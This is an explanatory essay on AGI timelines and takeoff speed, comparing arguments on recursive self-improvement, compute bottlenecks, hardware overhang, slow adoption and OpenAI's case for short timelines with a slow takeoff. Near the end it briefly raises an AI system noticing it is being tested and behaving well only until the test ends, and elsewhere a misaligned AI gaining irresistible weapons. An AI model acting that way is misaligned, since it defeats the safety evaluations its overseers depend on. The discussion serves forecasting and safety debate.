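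These estimates mostly concern what would happen after AI automates research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead examine whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Making algorithms twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points to the index. They take r to be 1, so progress would accelerate without more people or chips only if those 4.5 points doubled research productivity, which works out at roughly 15% per point. They roughly estimate that the actual increase is 9% per point and rising.

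So the loop was probably not self-sustaining when they wrote in September 2026. It could become self-sustaining before AI automates all research, and it could later stop being so. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". For example, if a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress has to come from other kinds of improvement.

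### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

Much of this case depends on AI labour making up for a shortage of other inputs to research. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needs as much computing power as today's models. But those AI researchers would all have to share the company's chips for their experiments. If they need big experiments, most of them would spend their time waiting for chips.

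*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this objection using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily companies switch between labour and computing power when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for computing power. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping unless computing power grows as well. An explosion would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

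Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, so a software explosion looks possible. But frontier models also became much larger over the same period, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of a frontier model instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

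We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what went into training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method only uses changes. But if the true ratio changed, both results could be wrong, and the near-zero one could be badly wrong.

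Even if σ is below 1, how far below matters a great deal. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation group METR, the AI Futures Project's median setting implies that labour and computing power are slight complements, with a σ of about 0.87. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power gets two thirds of the weight in the formula that combines the two inputs. Unlimited labour would then multiply research output by about 15 at a σ of 0.87, by 1.5 at 0.5, and by only 1.05 at 0.1. A 15-fold increase would still transform AI research, while a 5% increase would be hard to notice.

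The usual reply is that research would change, because a company with millions of AI researchers and few spare chips could choose projects that need a lot of thought and little computing power. Lifland gave this as one reason for expecting a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts. The researchers could design experiments more carefully, work more on theory, or learn to predict from much smaller tests how an idea will perform at full scale. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests.

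For this reply to support an explosion, the researchers have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to do this raises the number of useful experiments only once. More efficient algorithms make the experiments cheaper, but they also let the company train a larger frontier model for the same money, so the experiments have to grow again.

Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, so the reply has some basis. The transformer counts against it, however, because someone who had tested transformers only in tiny runs would have underestimated them. On present evidence, more AI labour would probably get around part of the shortage, but there is little reason to be confident it could do so for five doublings in a row.

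Progress could be very fast even without an explosion. METR's model leaves out research taste and excludes full automation of AI research, so the fast progress in it comes from growth in chips and partial automation. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032, and in most simulations research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher. The model doesn't forecast what happens after full automation, so it gives no estimate of how long the rest of takeoff would last.

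In the model, each human or AI coder has much less computing power than today if automation happens by about 2030, but about as much as today if it happens around 2035, because the supply of chips has had time to catch up. The compute objection is therefore strongest against the combination of early AGI and a fast takeoff.

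## The case that long timelines end in a sudden takeoff

If AGI is a long way off, a shortage of chips is less likely to slow the takeoff, because companies will have spent years making more. Suppose today's methods lack some essential idea and nobody finds it until the 2040s. Whoever finds it could apply it using an enormous stock of hardware built for other purposes, and AI might go from unimpressive to overwhelming within months.

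This view combines the claim that an AGI built later will have more hardware to use with the claim that the last stretch of research will be short whenever it happens. Only the first claim gives a reason to expect a faster takeoff if AGI comes later.

### Late because of software or late because of hardware

The first claim goes back to a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which discusses an argument that several prominent AI researchers had made. They argued that computers more powerful than the human brain would be cheap within several decades, and that software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

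Critics usually attacked the second step, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, had some sympathy with them. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but AI's intelligence hadn't increased nearly as much. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights, which extra researchers could do little to speed up.

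But Sandberg argued that anyone who accepts this should expect a sharper takeoff as well as a later one. If hardware is the limit, AGI arrives as soon as some project can afford to run it, probably on one of the largest computers in the world. Little computing power is left for a second copy, so growth is at first only about as fast as growth in hardware. If software is the limit, hardware becomes sufficient years before anyone knows how to write the software. The first working system can then run as many copies, or as one very fast or very large mind. Salamon (2011) also argued that by the time somebody has written the software, the available hardware may run it far faster than a human thinks.

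Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. This seems too strong, because AGI could also be late if it needs much more computing power than people in 2010 thought. Hardware would then be the limit, and there would be no spare computing power. A late date is evidence for a sudden takeoff only to the extent that it shows software caused the delay.

### How much difference ten years makes

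Suppose the world's chips could run a million copies of a human-level AI today if anyone knew how to write one. Suppose also that total computing power doubles every two years, and that the project that finds the missing idea controls 1% of that power.

| | Idea found in year 5 | Idea found in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| World computing power, relative to today | 5.7 times | 181 times |
| Copies the world's chips could run | 5.7 million | 181 million |
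| Copies the project could run | 57,000 | 1.8 million |
| Copies the project could run at 100 times human speed | 570 | 18,000 |

Waiting ten more years multiplies every figure by 32 if computing power doubles every two years, and by 1,024 if it doubles every year. In Sandberg's hardware-limited case, by contrast, the project starts with about one copy whichever year it succeeds. With a two-year doubling time and no improvement in software, it would take over 30 years to reach 57,000 copies.

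Going from 57,000 copies to 1.8 million might not speed up research very much. Sandberg argued that AGI would be late because research depends on steps that have to happen in order, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten. If that is true of human researchers, it is presumably true of AI ones. Running the copies faster should help more. At 100 times human speed, a researcher gets through a century of thinking in a year, although it still has to wait for experiments to finish.

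The contrast with an early AGI is also weaker than it was in 2010. Sandberg assumed that if researchers could barely afford an AI, running it would take up most of their hardware. But training a modern AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the first AGI could immediately run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues' estimate of two million AI researchers at one leading company was for chips that exist now. An early AGI would therefore also have a lot of hardware, though a late one would have more.

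Daniel Kokotajlo still finds the argument tempting, although the AI Futures Project model he helped build gives the opposite result, with earlier arrivals tending to have faster takeoffs. In December 2025 he wrote that he wasn't sure the model's result was correct, and that part of him thought takeoff should be extremely fast on longer timelines. His reasons were that vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then, and that the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. He said he wanted to think about it more, so this is a hunch rather than a forecast.

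### Why the last stretch might be short

A large stock of chips doesn't make a takeoff sudden if the new method takes 20 years to mature. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes have both argued, for different reasons, that the method would mature quickly.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each fission sets off k more on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Similarly, an AI that improves itself either stalls without outside help or starts a chain of improvements that keeps going. Yudkowsky expected the zone between stalling and sustained improvement to be narrow, so decades of stalling might be followed by an explosion. Either a basic breakthrough or the use of an unprecedented amount of computing power could set it off.

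The explosion doesn't depend on new chip factories, because an AI that can choose its investments will prefer the ones with the fastest returns, such as rewriting its own code or renting more computers. Yudkowsky's example is that a 100-fold return in a year is much worse than a 0.1% return in an hour if the AI can keep reinvesting, since 0.1% an hour compounds to about 6,300-fold over a year.

Yudkowsky also considers a case that fits long timelines well. Suppose engineers need 80 years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an early human species. Yudkowsky would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to reach the level of modern humans, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. The two share most of their machinery, so anyone who can build the first should be close to building the second.

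Yudkowsky notes that this could fail if AI matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without working anything like *Homo erectus*, much as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. Language models look a lot like this exception. They acquired many human abilities from human text, without engineers first building anything resembling an animal brain, so the evolutionary timetable is weak evidence of how far they have left to go. The zone between stalling and exploding also doesn't look very narrow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI in 2026 was noticeably speeding up AI research but not yet sustaining its own progress.

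Yudkowsky gives no date for an intelligence explosion and lists its timing among the things we probably can't know. His paper supports a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't support long timelines or claim that waiting makes takeoff faster.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) estimates, with a lot of hedging, that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. Byrnes thinks that language models will never become AGI, however much companies scale them up, because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. As evidence that this core is simple, Byrnes points out that the brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome and had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans with that same design, unmodified, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Researchers have dozens of theories about how the cortex (the brain's folded outer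 layer) works, but nobody has used one to write a program that can do what the cortex does.

Byrnes expects the following once somebody works it out:

- Training a human-level AI from scratch will take something like one consumer gaming chip. That is about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the leading language model of 2022.
- Getting from a method that seems irrelevant to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* has millions. A team of 15 people could do 30 person-years of work in two years.
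- The calendar time will be anywhere from two years down to almost nothing, if a single training run passes both thresholds.

None of this requires AI to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's equation, Byrnes attributes a fast takeoff to low recalcitrance, while the forecasters in the previous section attribute it to a huge increase in research effort.

The visible stage would be brief partly because language models are already so good. A new method will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't, and Byrnes thinks most of the work on it will be done by then. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. Language models get human-level knowledge easily by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks imitation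 has a natural ceiling.

If Byrnes is right, though, the date when superintelligence arrives hardly affects takeoff speed. A superintelligence that can be trained on a gaming chip doesn't need 15 more years of data centres, so there would be a huge compute overhang even if somebody discovered how to build it tomorrow. Byrnes's argument can therefore lead someone to expect both long timelines and a fast takeoff, but it gives no reason to think that a longer wait would make takeoff faster.

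### How often one invention changes everything

A natural objection is that technology doesn't usually advance this suddenly. The main attempt to check is *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts. The group looked for cases where one advance pushed some measure of progress well above its previous trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate.

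AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that abruptly and clearly contributed more to progress than a typical century would.

Each was worth more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers had picked trends that they thought might contain jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) treats the result as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Even jumps worth more than about ten years of progress seem rare, according to AI Impacts. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reports that it has seen no argument that justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, though it considers the question open.

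Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when somebody could have invented them years earlier. Byrnes lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Wheels on suitcases show that people can miss an obvious idea for decades, but not that such an idea will be powerful. The chain reaction is a better parallel, but it is only one case.

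The study is good evidence against expecting a sudden jump by default. It is weaker evidence about a world in which today's methods have already stalled. If AI had barely improved for 15 years, even a modest invention would equal decades of progress at that rate, so it would be easier for a jump to count as large when measured in years of progress. A takeoff can also be fast without a large initial jump, if a small advance is enough for AI to start improving itself.

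### Whether the first version could use the chips

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts for the sake of argument that AGI will need a new approach, but still expects a slower takeoff than Byrnes does. The commenter argues that Christiano's point that a worse version comes first applies to new approaches too. Learning to match top experts might take the worse version 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but somebody would build it anyway on a big cluster. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

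This is also a serious problem for the hardware argument. With more chips, cruder software can reach human level. A large stock of chips therefore means that the first working version arrives earlier but is inefficient, so running it takes up much of the stock. If each copy in the earlier example needed 1,000 times as much computing power, the project that succeeded in year 15 would start with 1,800 copies instead of 1.8 million.

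Kokotajlo's second reason is a reply to this. A wasteful first version has a lot of room for improvement, and a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency is only about ten doublings. The project would have its 1.8 million copies within a year if each doubling took a month, but would need a decade if each took a year. So the speed of takeoff again depends on how quickly AI can improve its own software, not only on how many chips there are.

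Byrnes doubts there will be a long wasteful stage. For progress to be smooth, something must keep the new method short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work while still letting it be impressive, and Byrnes can't think of anything that would. Researchers who got stuck could also consult some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers, which would suddenly make sense once somebody understood the brain in outline.

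The commenter thinks that computing efficiency is such an obstacle. A simple core can also be slow to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing that core took years of research. The AlphaZero comparison is also less favourable than it sounds. By the commenter's estimate, going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, the commenter expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

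The commenter also expects people to combine early versions of the new method with language models and imitation of human data, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation is the wrong thing to add, because a person who hears something baffling says "huh?" instead of learning to repeat it. People and language models may differ in this way, but that doesn't show that a mixture would fail. Companies would have a strong incentive to try one, and any useful mixture would give some warning.

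### Whether AI would find the missing idea first

Unless governments halt development, which a later section covers, AGI can be decades away only if today's AI can neither become AGI nor find the idea that would lead to it. If AI researchers found the missing idea in 2028, takeoff might still be sudden, but timelines would be short and the stock of chips would have had little time to grow.

Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only as earlier research tools did, and compares them to Google and standard programming libraries. One of Byrnes's analogies is weaker now than when Byrnes made it. To show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite large rewards, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved, even with a million-dollar prize on offer.

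In November 2026, 17 months after Byrnes's essay, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

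This is evidence that AI can help to find ideas that people have missed for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that AI can find a new kind of learning algorithm, because no program can verify that an algorithm is the path to AGI, so researchers have to try it. But on Byrnes's own view, trying it would take little compute. If the right algorithm trains on a handful of chips in a couple of weeks, a company with millions of AI researchers could test a great many candidates at once, and the shortage of chips for experiments would hardly matter. That makes it harder to believe that the right algorithm would stay undiscovered for decades once AI can do competent research.

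Byrnes's second reply is that it matters little who makes the discovery, because the world afterwards would be just as dangerous if a language model made it. This is a fair defence of the sudden takeoff, but it gives up the claim that timelines are long.

The two usual candidates for what is missing are continual learning and data efficiency. Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience after training, as a new employee does over months in a job. Data efficiency means learning from few examples, as a child learns to speak from far less language than a language model needs. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo singled out these two after complaining that most of the supposed limits of deep learning had been overcome one after another. He thought there had been some progress on both, but wouldn't have been very surprised if it covered only a small fraction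 of the distance to human level. He also thought it plausible that human-level performance on either was only a few years away.

Kokotajlo doubted that AI needed either one to automate AI research. An AI company could pool what all its deployed agents learn, which might make up for each of them learning slowly. It could also give models huge collections of notes, update them regularly and quickly build new training exercises for whatever they were bad at. He expected that once these systems had dramatically sped up research, they would soon produce the missing paradigm shifts. If such partial substitutes work, they make a sudden takeoff less likely, because AI would become more useful with each improvement rather than all at once after a single discovery.

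The dispute was still open in late 2026. That July, Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* arguing that the many efficiency gains in language models came from features a brain-like AI wouldn't share, so they weren't evidence against a short last stretch. The Riemann proof shows that AI could contribute a crucial idea to a famous problem despite any remaining gaps in continual learning and data efficiency. It doesn't show that either gap has closed, since a model can do brilliant work on one problem without being able to learn a new job over a year.

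If the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is right, far more researchers than ever before will soon be looking for whatever AI still lacks. Timelines would then be long only if AI needed an idea that none of those researchers could find.

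## The case that progress is slow both before and after AGI

Even if no idea is missing, AGI could also be decades away if every further step in AI takes a lot of work. The steps after AGI would then probably take a lot of work too, so takeoff would be slow. A related view is that AI will improve quickly, but people, firms and regulators will take decades to put it to use.

Forethought assumes that takeoff would be slower if companies fully automate AI research only by 2045 than if they do so by 2027 or 2035, partly because improvements that are hard, expensive or slow to make would delay both AGI and the progress after it. Forethought also points out that AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software is the fastest of these feedback loops and AI will probably automate it first, so a late intelligence explosion is more likely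 to depend on building factories.

The point about factories doesn't fit the 2045 scenario very well. If nobody has fully automated AI research before then, the software loop hasn't yet run at full strength, and it could start in 2045 with better factories. The argument works better if AI had done most of the research since, say, 2030 and progress still hadn't taken off. The argument from difficulty seems sounder, but it assumes that the later steps are about as hard as the earlier ones. If Byrnes is right that AI lacks one simple idea, the later steps might be much easier.

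### Twenty years to automate remote work

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the AI trends group Epoch AI, gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He starts from revenue. People worldwide earn very roughly $20 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, so AI that did all of those jobs might bring in about that much. In 2024, buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings, or seven to eight years at one doubling a year.

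Erdil expects growth to slow, as it usually does in young industries. Internet companies' revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Even a mild slowdown adds a lot of time. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 25% longer than the one before, the whole climb would take about 18 years.

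Revenue is a questionable measure of AI's abilities, because it depends on what customers have already bought. A lab could build AI capable of all remote work long before anyone had bought $20 trillion worth of it. Erdil therefore needs another reason to think AI's abilities won't get far ahead of revenue, and the main one is doubt about a software intelligence explosion. Real research jobs are messy, so Erdil doesn't expect AI to automate them much sooner than other remote work. Erdil also expects shortages of data and computing power for experiments to stop a software-only explosion.

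Erdil gives a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. But Erdil calls the arguments against this "not very strong" and puts the chance at about 50% if they fail. Those numbers imply about 80% confidence in the arguments. That seems high for arguments Erdil considers weak, although the ten-year limit and the strict definition might explain some of the gap.

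The first AI workers may also be expensive. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but OpenAI's Deep Research tool is less than ten times faster at online research. Erdil connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines have the greatest advantage at tasks that evolution never optimised the human brain to do. If the pattern continues, AI will have little advantage in speed or cost on the last tasks it learns. Automating all remote work would then take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. By Erdil's estimates, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 had about 1/2,500 of the computing power of all human brains.

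This is a good reason to doubt that AGI would replace most workers overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt a fast takeoff. Speeding up AI research would take far fewer AI workers than replacing everyone who could work from home.

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, expect the economy eventually to double every year or two. They expect this to happen after AI has automated much of the economy, when the resulting output can pay for more chips, factories and automation. They therefore expect a slow takeoff if takeoff is measured up to AGI, but not necessarily if it is measured from AGI onward.

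### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect change to remain gradual for as far ahead as they think anyone can usefully predict. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI is important but that its largest effects will take decades, because a technology has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give an example in which somebody invents language models, a company turns them into a code editor, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people adapt to having highly personalised software.

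This prediction could hold even if AI research keeps advancing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether anyone agrees with them. The relevant evidence is how people use AI. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. But barriers to adoption can fall quickly. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically.

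Narayanan's (2026) keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?*, put more weight on reliability. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, which makes it hard to use without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

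Even a reliable agent speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of software engineering before AI. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what customers receive. If AI did the coding third instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would go only 1.5 times as fast. The economics essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls the remaining steps "weak links". It notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

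AI research has weak links too, because experiments need chips and some steps can't start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that having to do steps in order hasn't mattered much so far, because research has mostly lacked people and money. The order could matter a great deal once a company can add millions of AI researchers faster than it can work out how to divide the work among them.

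Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI could handle a whole research project. They gave an AI system the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on hypotheses too early, failed to backtrack when its methods didn't work, and left much of its time and computing power unused.

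Other tests from autumn 2026 are more mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. It also mentions an analysis in which AI's research taste had doubled every three months since December 2025 and passed an expert baseline.

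These results suggest that AI couldn't yet replace a good researcher on open-ended projects. They are poor evidence that AI will take decades to get there, since each measures its abilities at a single point in time and two of them cover only one or two research problems.

Narayanan's more general reason for expecting a long wait for humanlike AI is that AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, and creativity is very hard to check. In the July keynote, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later fits the claim about easily checked work, since a computer can check a proof, but it makes the claim about creativity harder to defend.

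### AGI soon, the physical world later

Narayanan also said in the keynote that AGI is, in one sense, already here, because today's models could transform the economy even if they never improved, once people made them reliable, connected them to existing systems, supplied the unwritten knowledge of each profession and changed the laws that prevent their use. Narayanan thinks this could take a couple of decades. By that definition, Narayanan, one of the best-known opponents of fast takeoff, has shorter AGI timelines than the AI Futures Project.

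Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who don't worry much about extinction hold some version of this view. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suggests asking how much physical technology would advance each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace, once AI had automated the intellectual work of science. The rates in this table are invented, but they show why the answer matters.

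| View | Years of progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 400 | 200 years |
| Slow takeoff | 10 | 5 years |
| No real takeoff | 1.2 | About 7 months |

Three people could all expect automated science in 2028 and pick different rows. Someone in the top row would think that the first country to automate science could dominate every other, and that a misaligned AI could soon have weapons nobody could resist. They would also think it very valuable to slow AI down by a year or two, so that people had some time to adjust to the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200. Someone in the bottom row would see little reason to hurry or to slow down. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports a similar spread among published forecasts, in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next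 decade.

Some of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. Cotra thinks that people with the shortest timelines often have a weak form of AGI in mind. This makes their takeoffs look longer, because a weaker AGI has further to go before it becomes superintelligent.

Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a later date for automated science. The post doesn't argue for this, but its description of fast and slow takeoffs suggests a reason. On the fast view, AI can accelerate its own progress through software alone. On the slow view, AI strongly accelerates its own progress only once it has also automated the physical side of making AI, including the chips. A forecaster who thinks software can't do much by itself after science is automated has less reason to expect software to bring that date forward.

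The reasoning applies less well to Narayanan's argument, because the bottlenecks he describes mostly slow the use of AI rather than its development. Clinical trials and cautious regulators, for example, do little to stop companies from building a better model. So it is coherent to expect AGI soon and its effects much later, provided the bottlenecks persist.

### Whether AI could remove the bottlenecks

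AI that can automate science could also work on whatever is slowing science down. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

Narayanan's example of a bottleneck is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Suppose a new drug takes five years of research and ten years of trials. AIs that thought 50 times as fast as human researchers might cut the research to about five weeks, but the drug would still take just over ten years. If they also found a way to halve the length of the trials, the total would fall to about five years.

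Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, partly accept this. Announcing a new research organisation, STABL, they wrote that the analysis should start by pointing out the trials, then ask whether computer simulations could do some of the testing and how regulators might change. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace.

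How much AI could speed up progress depends on the bottleneck. A government can change a procurement rule in a month if it wants to. But finding out whether a drug harms people after five years takes five years, unless a simulation is good enough to trust, and checking the simulation may itself require long trials. Software has few such delays, so AI could transform it long before medicine.

Another objection is that people underrate how much progress depends on thinking. In a civilisation where everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and the cleverest person was only as clever as today's median, technology would surely advance much more slowly than ours does. AI as far ahead of us as we are of that civilisation might find faster experiments, or ways to do without some of them. This is a good reason not to assume that today's delays are permanent, but we can't infer from it how many AI would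 remove.

Even in Cotra's slow takeoff, which allows for physical bottlenecks, automated science leads to an unrecognisable world within years. Someone who expects this to take decades has to think AI will help little with building factories, running trials and persuading institutions to change. Narayanan and Kapoor think better technical design can't overcome most of these limits, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

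Slow adoption also gives only limited protection against the dangers at the top of Cotra's table, because someone making a biological weapon doesn't have to wait for a regulator the way a hospital does with a new drug. Narayanan and Kapoor treat safety as a largely separate question, and argue that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. They say it is coherent to accept their economic argument and reject their argument about control, so a person could expect AI to take decades to transform medicine and still fear what it might do next year.

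## The case that short timelines with a slow takeoff are safest

OpenAI's leaders have called an early AGI with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. Altman (2023) wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that coordination seemed easier if AGI came soon. He thought takeoff would probably also be slower in that case, because there would be less of a compute overhang (computing power that exists but that nobody has yet used for larger training runs). A slower takeoff, he argued, would leave more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe and to adapt to it.

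In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that a gradual transition would let people and governments see what was happening, try the systems themselves and write regulations. He still expected the final stages to go quickly, even if the transition started slowly.

This view is convenient for a company that makes money by building AI quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that has always pumped oil, plans to continue, and promises to deal with climate change superbly later. The suspicion is reasonable, but a convenient argument can still be right, and Altman's sentence gives only part of this one.

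### The argument in full

Later in 2023, two writers outside OpenAI tried to set out the argument so well that Altman would recognise it as his own. Neither of them fully believed it. Their version goes roughly as follows:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes soon.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it.
4. People could use those months well enough to get through safely.

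The writers granted that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, since people would have more time to prepare beforehand and just as much time during takeoff. Early AGI is a drawback they accepted only to get a slower takeoff, so their argument gives no reason to hurry unless hurrying slows takeoff.

A slow takeoff may be safer partly because researchers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which works only if the gap between generations isn't too large. But a slow takeoff also gives more companies and countries time to build powerful AI, and competition may push them to release it before it is safe. Because of this worry, one participant in the debate tentatively picked the opposite combination, long timelines with a fast takeoff, as the safest. The two writers replied that short timelines limit the problem, because a few Western companies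 would probably still be in the lead.

They gave similar reasons for expecting coordination to be easier early on. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading labs, all Western, and most accepted that AI could be extremely dangerous. Training a leading model took so many chips that it was obvious who was doing it. Later there might be more labs, some less cautious, and training might become cheap enough to hide. They admitted that awareness of the risks might also grow, which would make coordination easier.

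Having few labs helps only if those labs try to coordinate. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT probably brought AGI closer and intensified the race. A lab that reaches AGI early by racing may undo the expected benefit of early arrival.

The last step needs labs to stop when a test reveals dangerous abilities, and needs AI assistants to do much of the research on alignment (getting AI to want what its developers intend). The writers hoped that checking this research would be much easier than doing it. That seems right for a proof or a piece of code, but more doubtful for the claim that a system cleverer than its examiners is safe, because the system might notice it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends.

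### What a month is worth

Time during takeoff has some advantages. Researchers can experiment on very powerful systems only once those systems exist. Governments usually regulate in response to something they can see, and people learn to live with AI by using it.

One commenter roughly estimated the effect of a pause. Suppose better chips and better algorithms contribute equally to AI progress, and labs stop AI research for six months while chips keep improving. The better chips would make three months' worth of progress possible, and labs would catch up on it quickly when they resumed. The pause would add six months at today's level of AI but take away three months at a more advanced level.

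A lab that refuses to pause makes the opposite trade, giving up six months now for three months later. The lab gains only if a later month is worth more than two of today's. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. In that case, the three later months are worth 30 of today's, for a net gain of 24. If a later month is worth only 1.5 of today's, the lab loses the equivalent of 1.5 of today's months.

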